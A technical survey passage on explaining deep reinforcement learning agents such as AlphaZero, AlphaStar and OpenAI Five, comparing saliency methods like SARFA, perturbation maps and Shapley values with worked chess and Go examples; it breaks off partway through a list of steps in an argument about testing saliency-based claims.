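# Interpreting deep reinforcement learning agents with large action spaces or self-play training

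## What these agents compute, and what an explanation of them could be

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and any reasons for a choice lie in millions of numbers set by training rather than by a person. In 2016 one such agent, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, by four games to one, with a few moves that surprised the commentators (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to find out why agents act as they do and to explain it in terms a person can follow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the subject.

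An agent is harder to explain when it chooses from thousands of possible actions, because any explanation of its choice has to address the many actions it did not take. An agent that learned by self-play, from games against copies of itself, is also harder to explain because its behaviour is not based on human examples.

### One chess move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) prints ten of the games that DeepMind's program AlphaZero played against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine. In one of them, Stockfish played White and the game began 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, with White's bishop attacking the knight on c6. AlphaZero replied 3...Nf6, bringing out its other knight, and won on move 67.

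The *state* is the information available to the agent when it chooses an action. For AlphaZero, this is the current board, the positions just before it, and some extra facts, such as which side may still castle. The *action* here is 3...Nf6, and the *action space* is the set of actions the agent can choose from, thirty of which were legal in this position. The *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come. In chess, the only reward comes at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss.

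Two expected returns follow from these. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent keeps to the policy $\pi$, and the *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and keeps to $\pi$ afterwards. The value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the policy:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy plays 3...Nf6 with probability 0.6, 3...a6 with 0.3 and 3...d6 with 0.1, and that the three Q-values are 0.05, 0.03 and −0.10. The value of the position is then 0.030 + 0.009 − 0.010 = 0.029, slightly better than a draw for Black. The opponent is part of the environment here, so the next state AlphaZero faces is the board after White's reply.

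A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one stretch of play, such as all 67 moves of this game. Trajectories can pass through too many states to list. Plaat estimates that chess has about $10^{47}$.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network, with parameters $\theta$, maps a state $s$ to two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move, and the number $v$ estimates the outcome of the game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which the state passes through a stack of twenty blocks of layers and then into two small output networks, the policy head and the value head.

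The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the present position and walks down the tree of possible continuations. At every position on the way it follows the move with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, $N(s)$ is the sum of those counts over all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and the second favours moves with a high network probability and few simulations. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the resulting $v$ in the average of every move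 on the path, switching the sign for the opponent's moves.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. The share of simulations that went to each move at the root of the tree forms a new probability distribution, $\mathbf{n}$. The agent draws its move from $\mathbf{n}$ in training games and plays the most visited move in matches.

AlphaZero plays both sides of each training game in this way until the game ends with a result $z$. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

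$$l=(z-v)^2-\mathbf{n}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, and the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's visit counts. The last term, with its small constant $k$, keeps the parameters from growing too large. Suppose that in the earlier chess position, 480 of the 800 simulations went to 3...Nf6, 240 to 3...a6 and 80 to 3...d6. If the network gave these moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the second term is about 1.05. Its minimum is 0.90, when the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so training nudges $\mathbf{p}$ towards those values. If $v$ was 0.03 and Black won, the first term is $0.97^2$, or about 0.94, and training nudges $v$ upwards.

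The better network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets. Silver and colleagues started from random parameters and, for chess, ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games.

AlphaZero learned without human games, but it was given the rules, and its inputs and outputs were shaped like the board. AlphaGo had learned first from the moves of human experts and then from self-play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) introduced a successor to AlphaGo that used no human data.

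AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, relies much more heavily on human data. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to predict human actions in recorded games, then penalised it whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the model trained on human games. In a simplified test setup, removing the human data lowered its rating from 1,540 to 149 points.

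*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that play Dota 2. The agents trained without search, playing 80% of their games against their current version and 20% against older ones. But people designed the reward, which included points for things like gathering resources, and wrote scripts that decided what items to buy. The value that such an agent learns is therefore an expected total of designed rewards, which does not necessarily track the chance of winning.

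These histories affect what we can conclude from finding a human concept in a network. AlphaStar's network may have learned the concept from the replays, but AlphaZero's cannot have learned it from human games.

### How many actions

The number of actions available to the agent differs by many orders of magnitude between games. An Atari joystick has nine positions and one button, which allows at most 18 actions. The board-game figures below come from Silver and colleagues, the Dota 2 figures from Berner and colleagues, and the StarCraft II figure from Vinyals and colleagues.

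| Game | What one action specifies | Size of the action space |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | joystick position, button | up to 18 |
| Go | a point on the board, or a pass | 362 |
| Chess | a piece's square, and how the piece moves | 4,672 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | as in chess, or a drop of a captured piece | 11,259 |
| Dota 2 | a command, its target, an offset, a delay | 8,000 to 80,000 on an average step |
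| StarCraft II | a command, a set of units, a target, a time for the next action | about $10^{26}$ |

Go has 362 actions, one for each of the 19 × 19 points plus the pass. Two players take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty point or passing, and stones never move after they are placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board. No move may recreate an earlier board position. The game ends when both players pass in turn, and the player whose stones occupy and surround more points wins.

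AlphaZero outputs its chess move probabilities as a stack of 73 layers, each with 8 × 8 squares. The square identifies the piece to move, and the layer identifies the type of move. Of the 73 layers, 56 represent straight-line moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight represent knight moves, and nine represent pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. For example, 3...Nf6 is the entry at g8 in one of the knight layers. Many entries can never be legal, such as a seven-square move off the edge of the board. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Berner and colleagues put the typical number of valid moves at about 35 in chess and 250 in Go.

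In Dota 2 the agent picks a command and fills in three parameters. The options multiply to 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations, but the game ignores some parameters for some commands and many targets are invalid, so the realistic range is much lower. In StarCraft II the action space is large mostly because the agent can command any subset of its units. Fifty units already have $2^{50}$ subsets, about $10^{15}$. (The original announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), gives $10^{26}$ as the average number of legal actions, a slightly stronger claim than the paper's "possible choices".) AlphaStar's network chooses the parts of an action one after another, each given the parts before it, so it never computes a probability for each combination.

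### What a large action space does to an explanation

A natural way to find out why an agent made a move is to change part of the state and measure how the move's probability changes. The result is harder to interpret when there are many actions, because the probabilities must sum to one and the edit may also change which moves are legal.

Removing Black's knight from c6 in the position above reduces the number of legal moves from thirty to twenty-five. The knight's five moves disappear, and the pawn on d7 loses both of its moves because it is now the only piece between White's bishop and Black's king. The pawn on c7, which the knight had blocked, gains two moves.

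If the seven lost moves had a combined probability of 0.15 and the two new ones get almost none, rescaling alone raises 3...Nf6 from 0.40 to 0.47, even if the network's raw score for it hasn't changed. It would be a mistake to read this increase as evidence that the knight on c6 had lowered the network's score for 3...Nf6, since the increase comes entirely from the loss of the other moves.

The question also needs to be more precise. "Why 3...Nf6?" has no single answer because it doesn't say which other move to compare it with. 3...Qg5 is worse because White's knight would take the queen. The choice between 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 is a matter of taste, since both are sound openings, and an explanation would have to compare an immediate attack on White's e4 pawn with an attack on the bishop. With thirty legal moves there are twenty-nine such contrasts, and whoever explains the move has to choose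 among them. StarCraft II has far too many alternatives to list, and one would first have to decide whether to explain the command, the units, the target or the timing.

### What self-play does to an explanation

An image classifier learns from labels that people wrote, so at least its outputs are human categories. AlphaZero learns from visit counts and game results, so an investigator who wants to explain it with a concept like "king safety" has to supply that concept and then show that something in the network corresponds to it. McGrath and colleagues found that many such concepts do have correlates in the network.

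The policy network also learns to approximate, in one pass, a distribution that took 800 search simulations to produce. The review *Chess AI* describes this as training the policy to "look ahead" in the search. The network might approximate the distribution by recognising patterns or by computing some future moves internally, and the training objective does not determine which.

"The agent" can mean the network alone or the network combined with search, and the two can select different moves. McGrath and colleagues examine only the network, and they warn that the move it ranks highest is not necessarily the one AlphaZero would play with search. Explaining why the network ranks a move highest is therefore at best part of explaining the move AlphaZero plays in a match.

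Self-play also affects what a value means. A Q-value of 0.05 is a forecast of the outcome if the agent's own policy plays both sides from then on, so a move that it rates as good may be good only against that kind of opponent. This is a limitation in some games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that self-play can cycle through strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and they trained AlphaStar against a league of opponents partly for this reason.

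### What to explain, and by what standard

An explanation can address a single decision, such as 3...Nf6, or behaviour over time, such as what the agent tends to do across many games or how a plan unfolds within one. It can also address the internal computation, meaning which of the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input) carry which information, and how they produce the output. Saulières sorts the literature by target into explanations of an action, of a sequence of interactions and of the whole policy, and places studies of a network's internal representations under the policy. Having no separate category for internal computation omits a distinction that matters for game-playing networks, because two networks could play the same moves through different internal computations.

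An explanation is *faithful* if it is true of the computation the agent performs. It is *useful* if it helps a person do something, such as predict the agent's next move, spot its mistakes or play better. An explanation can be one without the other. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero evaluates 80,000 chess positions a second, or 4.8 million in the minute it had for each move. A complete log of these positions would be a faithful account of the search, but no one could read it. A beginner can use the explanation "It develops a knight and attacks the pawn on e4", but it may have little to do with what went on in the network. In an earlier version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) worried that if strong networks had no representations that people can understand, explanations would tend to be "some alternative rationalisation"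 of what the model computes.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the agent or its input and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Testing whether it is useful requires an experiment with people, only some of whom get the explanation.

OpenAI Five offers an example of an explanation that meets one standard but not the other. Berner and colleagues attached small extra networks to the agent's internal state and trained them to predict, among other things, whether each hero would soon help destroy a given building. In the first game against the reigning world champions, the predictions for two heroes rose as the heroes attacked a tower and dropped back to zero when opponents chased them off. Berner and colleagues describe the drop as a change of plan. This description is good commentary and fits the replay. But training kept the building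 predictors from influencing the agent, and no experiment checked whether the agent used the same information when it chose its actions, so calling the drop a change of plan is still an interpretation.

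## Saliency maps for one action among many

A *saliency map* is one way to explain a single decision. It scores each part of the input by how much a chosen output depends on it, and researchers usually display the scores as shading over the screen or board. The idea comes from image classification, where the output to explain is normally a single label. With an agent, the investigator has to choose whether to explain the value, the whole policy or one action, and these choices lead to very different maps when there are hundreds of actions.

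### Gradients and perturbations

*Gradient* saliency uses the derivative of an output with respect to the input. For the Q-value of action $a$ in state $s_0$, this is

$$w=\left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Each number in $w$ corresponds to one pixel, and a large number means that a small change to that pixel would change the Q-value a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers for one action. The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so subtracting one action's map from another's gives a map of how each pixel affects the difference between their Q-values, which helps explain why the agent chose one action over the other. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists refinements that researchers have applied to agents, such as integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives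 along a path from a blank input to the real one.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) argue in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that gradients have a drawback, which is that they can favour changes to the input that have no physical meaning. In chess, for example, the input that records whether a white knight is on a4 is either 1 or 0. When the knight is there, the derivative describes the effect of lowering that input slightly below 1, which matches no chess position.

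*Perturbation* saliency makes a real change to part of the input and measures how the output changes. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of an Atari screen. Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$, $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $M(i,j)$ a mask that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades out over several pixels. The perturbed frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M(i,j))+A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

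where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original screen with a smudge at $(i,j)$. If the smudge covers the ball in Pong, the agent has less information about where the ball is. Each location then gets two scores, one for the policy and one for the value:

$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2 \qquad S_V=\tfrac12\left(V(I_{1:t})-V(I'_{1:t})\right)^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame perturbed. The vector $\pi_u$ holds the *logits*, the raw scores for the actions. The network turns them into probabilities with a *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials.

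A low score for the ball doesn't necessarily mean that the agent ignores it, because these agents remember earlier frames and the blur affects only the latest one. When Greydanus and colleagues looked at a Pong agent lining up a winning shot, the map highlighted almost nothing but the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the ball moves so predictably that the agent hardly needs to check it in each frame. Such readings are hypotheses, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested several of them with counterfactuals in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019).

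The policy score adds up changes over every action, so when there are many actions, most of the score can come from ones that barely changed. Suppose a perturbation lowers the chosen action's logit by 1.5 in a network with 362 actions. This contributes 1.1 to the score, but if the other 361 logits each move by 0.1, they contribute 1.8 in total. The problem is worse for AlphaZero's chess network, because nearly all of its 4,672 outputs correspond to illegal moves in any given position, and their logits would count too unless the investigator excluded them.

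Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, look only at the action that the agent chose. They perturb whole objects instead of patches. Their program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored images of them, then paints over one object with the background colour to make a new state $s_o$. The object's score is

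$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

A positive score means the action looks worse without the object, and a negative score means it looks better. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet could get a positive score and a ghost a negative one. The method is easy to apply to board games, where the objects are the pieces and painting over a piece means emptying its square.

### The move Bb6

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) use a chess position in *Explain Your Move* to show where both methods go wrong. White plays a bishop to b6, where it attacks both Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. The move works because White's knight on a4 protects the bishop. If the black queen takes the bishop, the knight takes the queen.

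White's queen, on d1, has no part in this. But removing it puts White far behind, which sharply changes the value of the position and the Q-value of every move, including Bb6. Both methods therefore mark the queen as important. Its score reflects how much the queen matters to the position overall and doesn't explain why White should prefer Bb6 to another move.

Removing Black's pawn on c6 leaves Bb6 about as good as before but improves another bishop move, Bb4. This changes the policy, so the policy score of Greydanus and colleagues marks the pawn even though it barely affects the value of Bb6. The Q-value score doesn't mark the pawn, because it uses only the value of Bb6.

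### SARFA

Puri and colleagues call their alternative SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. They want a score to be high only if the perturbation lowers the value of the chosen action more than the values of the others (*specificity*), and low if the perturbation mainly changes how the other actions compare with each other (*relevance*).

For specificity, they apply a softmax to the Q-values. The chosen action $\hat a$ gets the share

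$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

where $b$ runs over all the actions,

and the first ingredient of the score is the drop in this share when the state $s$ becomes the perturbed state $s'$:

$$\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

If a perturbation lowers every Q-value by the same amount $c$, the factor $e^{-c}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the share. It cancels, so $\Delta p$ is zero. Losing the white queen therefore gives a $\Delta p$ near zero, as long as it lowers every move's Q-value by about the same amount.

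For relevance, they leave out the chosen action and apply a softmax to the rest, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$ over the remaining actions. They compare this distribution before and after the perturbation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{KL}=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

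A divergence can be arbitrarily large, so they convert it into a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1 and take the harmonic mean of the two ingredients:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}} \qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is at most twice the smaller of its two inputs, so the score is close to zero if either input is. On puzzles where experts had marked the important pieces, the harmonic mean matched their marks better than $\Delta p$ or $K$ alone, and better than the average, geometric mean or minimum of the two.

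The formula only covers pieces that support the chosen move. Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1, but $\Delta p$ is negative when removing a piece makes the chosen move more attractive. The Q-value score can be positive or negative, so it can show that such a piece is an obstacle to the move.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent has three actions with Q-values (2, 1, 0) and chooses the first. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Removing each of three pieces has a different effect, roughly like removing the queen, the knight and the c6 pawn in the Bb6 position. For the older methods, we take the highest Q-value as the state's value and also use the Q-values as logits.

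| Piece resembles | Q-values after removal | Value score | Policy score | Drop in Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen on d1 | (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight on a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Pawn on c6 | (2, 3, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |

The value score does not distinguish between the three pieces. SARFA scores the queen-like piece zero, as intended, because all three Q-values fall together. For the knight-like piece, the chosen action's share falls from 0.67 to 0.21, so $\Delta p$ is 0.45. The other two actions keep their values, so $K$ is 1, and the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$ is 0.62.

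Removing the pawn-like piece leaves the chosen action's Q-value unchanged and raises only the second action's. By the relevance requirement the piece should score low, but it gets 0.55, almost as much as the knight. This is because the chosen action's softmax share drops by 0.41 when the second action improves. The relevance term is supposed to correct for this, but here the divergence is 0.17 and $K$ is 0.85, which lowers the score only from 0.58 to 0.55. If the second action improved without limit, the score would rise towards 0.71. The simple drop in the chosen action's Q-value correctly gives a score of zero.

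Whether zero is the right score depends on the question being asked. Without the pawn-like piece, the second action would have a Q-value of 3 and the agent would choose it. The piece is therefore a good explanation of why the agent chose the first action over the second, even if it has nothing to do with what makes the first action good. The relevance requirement excludes such explanations by definition.

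### What hundreds of actions do to the formula

The softmax also depends on the number of actions and on the scale of the Q-values. Take Go, with its 362 actions, and suppose that values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In the most clear-cut position possible, one move wins and the other 361 lose. The winning move's share is then

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+361\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.02$$

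So $\Delta p$ can't exceed about 2%, and no stone can score more than about 0.04, even if removing it turns the winning move into a losing one. If we multiply all the values by ten, the same move has a share of almost 1 and the stone can score close to 1, although the agent's preferences haven't changed. The formula has no scale factor, so its results depend on whether the values are game outcomes, points or pawns.

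Low scores are harmless if one only wants to rank the stones in a single position, but the scale of the Q-values also affects how the scores compare. Dividing every Q-value in the three-action example by ten lowers the knight-like piece from 0.62 to 0.09 and the pawn-like piece from 0.55 to 0.05, so the first goes from slightly ahead to nearly twice as high. The relevance term $K$ also has little effect when $\Delta p$ is tiny, because the harmonic mean is then about $2\Delta p$ whatever $K$ is. With Q-values between −1 and 1, the divergence can't exceed 4, so $K$ can't fall below 0.2, and even that would lower the highest possible score in the Go example only from 0.039 to 0.036.

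These calculations are illustrations, and a map can still look sensible in practice. Puri and colleagues tried SARFA on MiniGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, in a position where Black starts to surround four white stones. SARFA's map highlighted the four stones and the black stones around them, while the method of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted almost everything on the board. Most of Puri and colleagues' chess examples explain a version of Stockfish that uses search and a hand-built evaluation. Chess players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than without them.

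An investigator could avoid the problem of scale by replacing the Q-values in the formula with the policy's logits. The softmax then returns the network's own move probabilities, which can be close to 1 for an obvious move even in Go. But the map would explain the policy head, not the expected outcome of the move.

### Moves that appear and disappear

Removing a piece can also change which moves are legal, as with Black's knight on c6 in AlphaZero's game against Stockfish. Puri and colleagues therefore compare only the moves that are legal both before and after the removal, which would be twenty-three in that position. This eliminates the false increase caused by rescaling, because both softmaxes now cover the same moves.

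Comparing only moves that are legal both before and after a piece is removed has side effects. If removing the knight allowed a brilliant pawn move, the knight's score would not reflect it. Each piece is also scored against a slightly different set of alternatives. The most awkward case is the piece that makes the move. Removing the bishop makes Bb6 impossible, so the formula has nothing to compare. One map in *Explain Your Move*, for a queen sacrifice on h7, highlights the queen along with a rook and a bishop, so some rule outside the formula must have supplied the queen's score.

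Scoring pieces by removing them leaves other gaps. Puri and colleagues skip the king because a position without one is illegal, so it has no score. Empty squares have no score either, although Bb6 depends on b6 being empty. Redundant pieces are a more serious problem. If two knights guard b6, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the move fails if both are removed.

### Sharing the credit among features

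Shapley values address the problem of the two knights. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the features of a state as the players and the probability of an action as the result. Let $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent knows only the features in the set $C$, and let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features. The credit of feature $i$ is

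$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[\tilde\pi_s^a(C\cup\{i\})-\tilde\pi_s^a(C)\right]$$

The formula gives the average change in the probability when feature $i$ is revealed to the agent, taken over all orders of revealing the features one at a time. Suppose that Bb6 has probability 0.9 if the agent knows of at least one of the two knights and 0.1 if it knows of neither. The first knight revealed raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. Each knight comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4.

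This is the only way to divide the credit so that the credits add up to the total change in probability, features with equal effects get equal credit, a feature that never changes anything gets none, and when an agent mixes two policies, the credits mix in the same proportions.

A trained policy always receives the whole state, so it is hard to decide what an agent would do without access to a feature. Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states that the agent visits and that share the known features. This avoids impossible positions, but it can give credit to a feature that the policy never uses if that feature is correlated with one the policy does use. Filling in the unknown features independently of the known ones fixes this but brings back the impossible positions. In chess, the average would also be hard to estimate, because few positions after the opening occur twice.

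The assumption can determine the result even when the agent's behaviour is the same. In one of their examples, a car turns right at a junction where a sign gives a direction and a distance. If the car would turn at random without the direction, the direction gets all the credit, 0.5. If either piece of information would have been enough to make the car turn right, each gets 0.25.

Beechey and colleagues also distinguish between explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. If the left and right routes are equally long, the sign affects the car's behaviour (which way it turns) but not the outcome (how far it drives). The Q-value score of Iyer and colleagues explains a prediction, because it measures a change in the reward the network predicts, not in the reward the agent later collects.

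### Cost, and methods that learn to explain

A perturbation map needs a new evaluation for every feature. The starting position in chess takes thirty evaluations, one for removing each piece other than the kings. An Atari frame of 80 × 80 pixels would take 6,400, but Greydanus and colleagues cut this to about 256 by scoring one location in each 5 × 5 patch.

SARFA can take much more computation with a network like AlphaZero's, which outputs a policy and a single value but no Q-values. SARFA needs a Q-value for every legal move, and one way to get it is to play the move and evaluate the resulting position. With 150 stones on a Go board and about 210 legal moves, a single map would take about 32,000 evaluations. The same evaluations can then produce maps for the other moves with almost no extra computation. These maps can differ in useful ways. In one chess position, Puri and colleagues found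 that the pawn on g7 stood out in the map for Qd4, a move that protects it, but not in the maps for the two next-best moves.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a full chess board because the number of feature subsets doubles with each feature, and 32 pieces already give more than four billion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train two networks to estimate the values. The first predicts the probability of an action from an incomplete state. The second takes a state and an action and outputs the credit of every feature in one pass, so the computation per explanation no longer grows with the number of subsets.

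They tested this on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. With eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error against the exact values was below 0.01. The largest version has 36 features and at least $2.8\times10^{11}$ states. Training on it took about as many updates as with 24 features, but no one can compute its exact values to check the estimates. The estimates do look reasonable in one example from that version. The agent had made four guesses, and the last three were enough to show that the code contained one B and three Cs. Those three guesses received most of the credit.

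The second network takes the action as an input, so it doesn't need a separate output for each action. But it is trained on uniformly sampled actions, so in a game like Go, most of them would be moves the agent would never consider.

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a network called VisionMask to output one mask over the screen for each action. They apply the chosen action's mask to the screen, replace everything outside it with a constant value, and train the network so that the agent still chooses the same action. They also train it so that the agent has no preference among actions when it sees only the hidden part, and they add penalties to keep the masks small and smooth. In Super Mario Bros., the agent chose its original action from the masked screen 91% of the time, compared with 17% for both SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues.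 This comparison favours VisionMask because its training optimises almost exactly what the test measures. In a test that deleted the most important pixels first, SARFA did slightly better than VisionMask on the racing game Enduro.

The mask for a rejected move is also a poor guide to why the agent rejected it. In each training example, only the chosen action's mask has to preserve a decision, while the others only have to be small and smooth.

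In this literature, "multi-action" can refer to agents with only a few actions. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) group states by their Shapley values and look for a boundary between each pair of actions. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent has nine actions and thus 36 boundaries, while Go would have 65,341. Their features are sixteen numbers that a network extracts from the screen, so the resulting decision tree splits on conditions such as whether feature 12 is below 14,173. A person can follow the tree without learning anything about Pac-Man.

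Methods that need only the chosen action's output, such as gradients and the Q-value score, take the same amount of computation however many actions there are. SARFA needs a value for every action and VisionMask needs a mask for every action, which is feasible for Go's 362 actions but not for the $10^{26}$ of StarCraft II. But AlphaStar picks the parts of an action one after another, so an investigator could make one map for the choice of command, another for the units given the command, and so on. Each map would involve a manageable number of options but explain only one part of the action.

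## Whether saliency maps are true of the agent and useful to people

Researchers have separately tested whether saliency maps are faithful to the agent and whether they help people. Most tests of faithfulness used Atari agents, which have at most 18 actions, while the main study of usefulness involved chess players.

### Chess puzzles with and without a map

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles, each with one correct move, to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a strong club player. Players saw each puzzle either without a saliency map or with a map from one of three methods.

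| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, and worse with the other two kinds. The table gives no margins of error, but if each condition had a quarter of the 600 attempts, the gap of 15.7 points between SARFA and no map has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the attempts aren't independent because the same players and puzzles recur.

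The text of *Explain Your Move* doesn't always match these figures. It calls the maps of Iyer and colleagues "marginally better" than no map, but players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took 25 seconds longer. The introduction claims that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts the time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither number matches any single comparison in the table.

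A bigger problem is that a SARFA map explains one move, and when the program has solved the puzzle, that move is the answer. A player who sees the queen, rook and bishop highlighted for the queen sacrifice on h7 knows which three pieces to think about, and would have got much the same help from a friend who pointed at them. To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of a hint, one could give some players a map for a tempting wrong move and see whether they play it. People who use maps to check an agent don't know in advance whether its move is good, and the study doesn't test whether maps help them catch its mistakes.

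The program was also unsuited to questions about self-play. On their project page, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) write that they wanted to understand AlphaZero's moves. But their chess experiments mainly used Stockfish 10, which has no neural network that learned from self-play. An appendix shows one example from a reinforcement learning agent that they call LeelaZero. The solution to a chess puzzle follows from the rules, so any program that searches deeply enough should assign similar values when a piece is removed. The maps may therefore depend more on the position than on Stockfish. They are fine for teaching chess, but they are weak evidence about what a neural network computes.

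### Agreement with experts

Puri and colleagues also asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and took a majority vote. They released the result as the *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020). SARFA matched the experts' marks better than the two older methods did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. This means SARFA scores a randomly chosen marked piece higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92% of the time.

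They then removed a random piece that the experts considered unimportant from each position and, in a second version, a random piece that SARFA rated unimportant. The area stayed at 0.92 both times. So the average agreement with experts is stable, though individual maps could still have changed.

None of this measures whether the maps are faithful to the agent. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that the comparison shows whether the maps match human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's.

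Disagreement is just as hard to interpret with self-play networks. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) assigns credit to groups of stones according to their effect on a Go network's value. Go players could not work out why one group of three stones should favour Black, and in another game the method gave a low value to a black stone that they considered valuable. The network may have detected something that the players missed, or the method may have assigned the credit badly. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) argue more generally in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* that human judges can't tell whether a strange result comes from the network or from the saliency method. The results can't be checked against a correct answer either, because no metric exists for the true credit of a pattern of stones, as *Towards Attributions of Input Variables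 in a Coalition* (2023) notes in its study of the open-source Go program KataGo.

### From a map to a claim about the agent

Atrey and colleagues examine what people conclude from a map. Their argument has four steps:

1. A map records how the network's output responds to changed pixels. Concepts such as "enemy" or "aiming" come from the person looking at the map, so an explanation in those terms is a hypothesis.
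2. The hypothesis should name the salient concept, the representation that the agent has supposedly learned, and the behaviour that results.
3. A trained network no longer changes. If it has learned to represent the concept, the concept should stay salient when someone alters the game in ways that preserve it. The hypothesis therefore predicts the result of an intervention on the game state.
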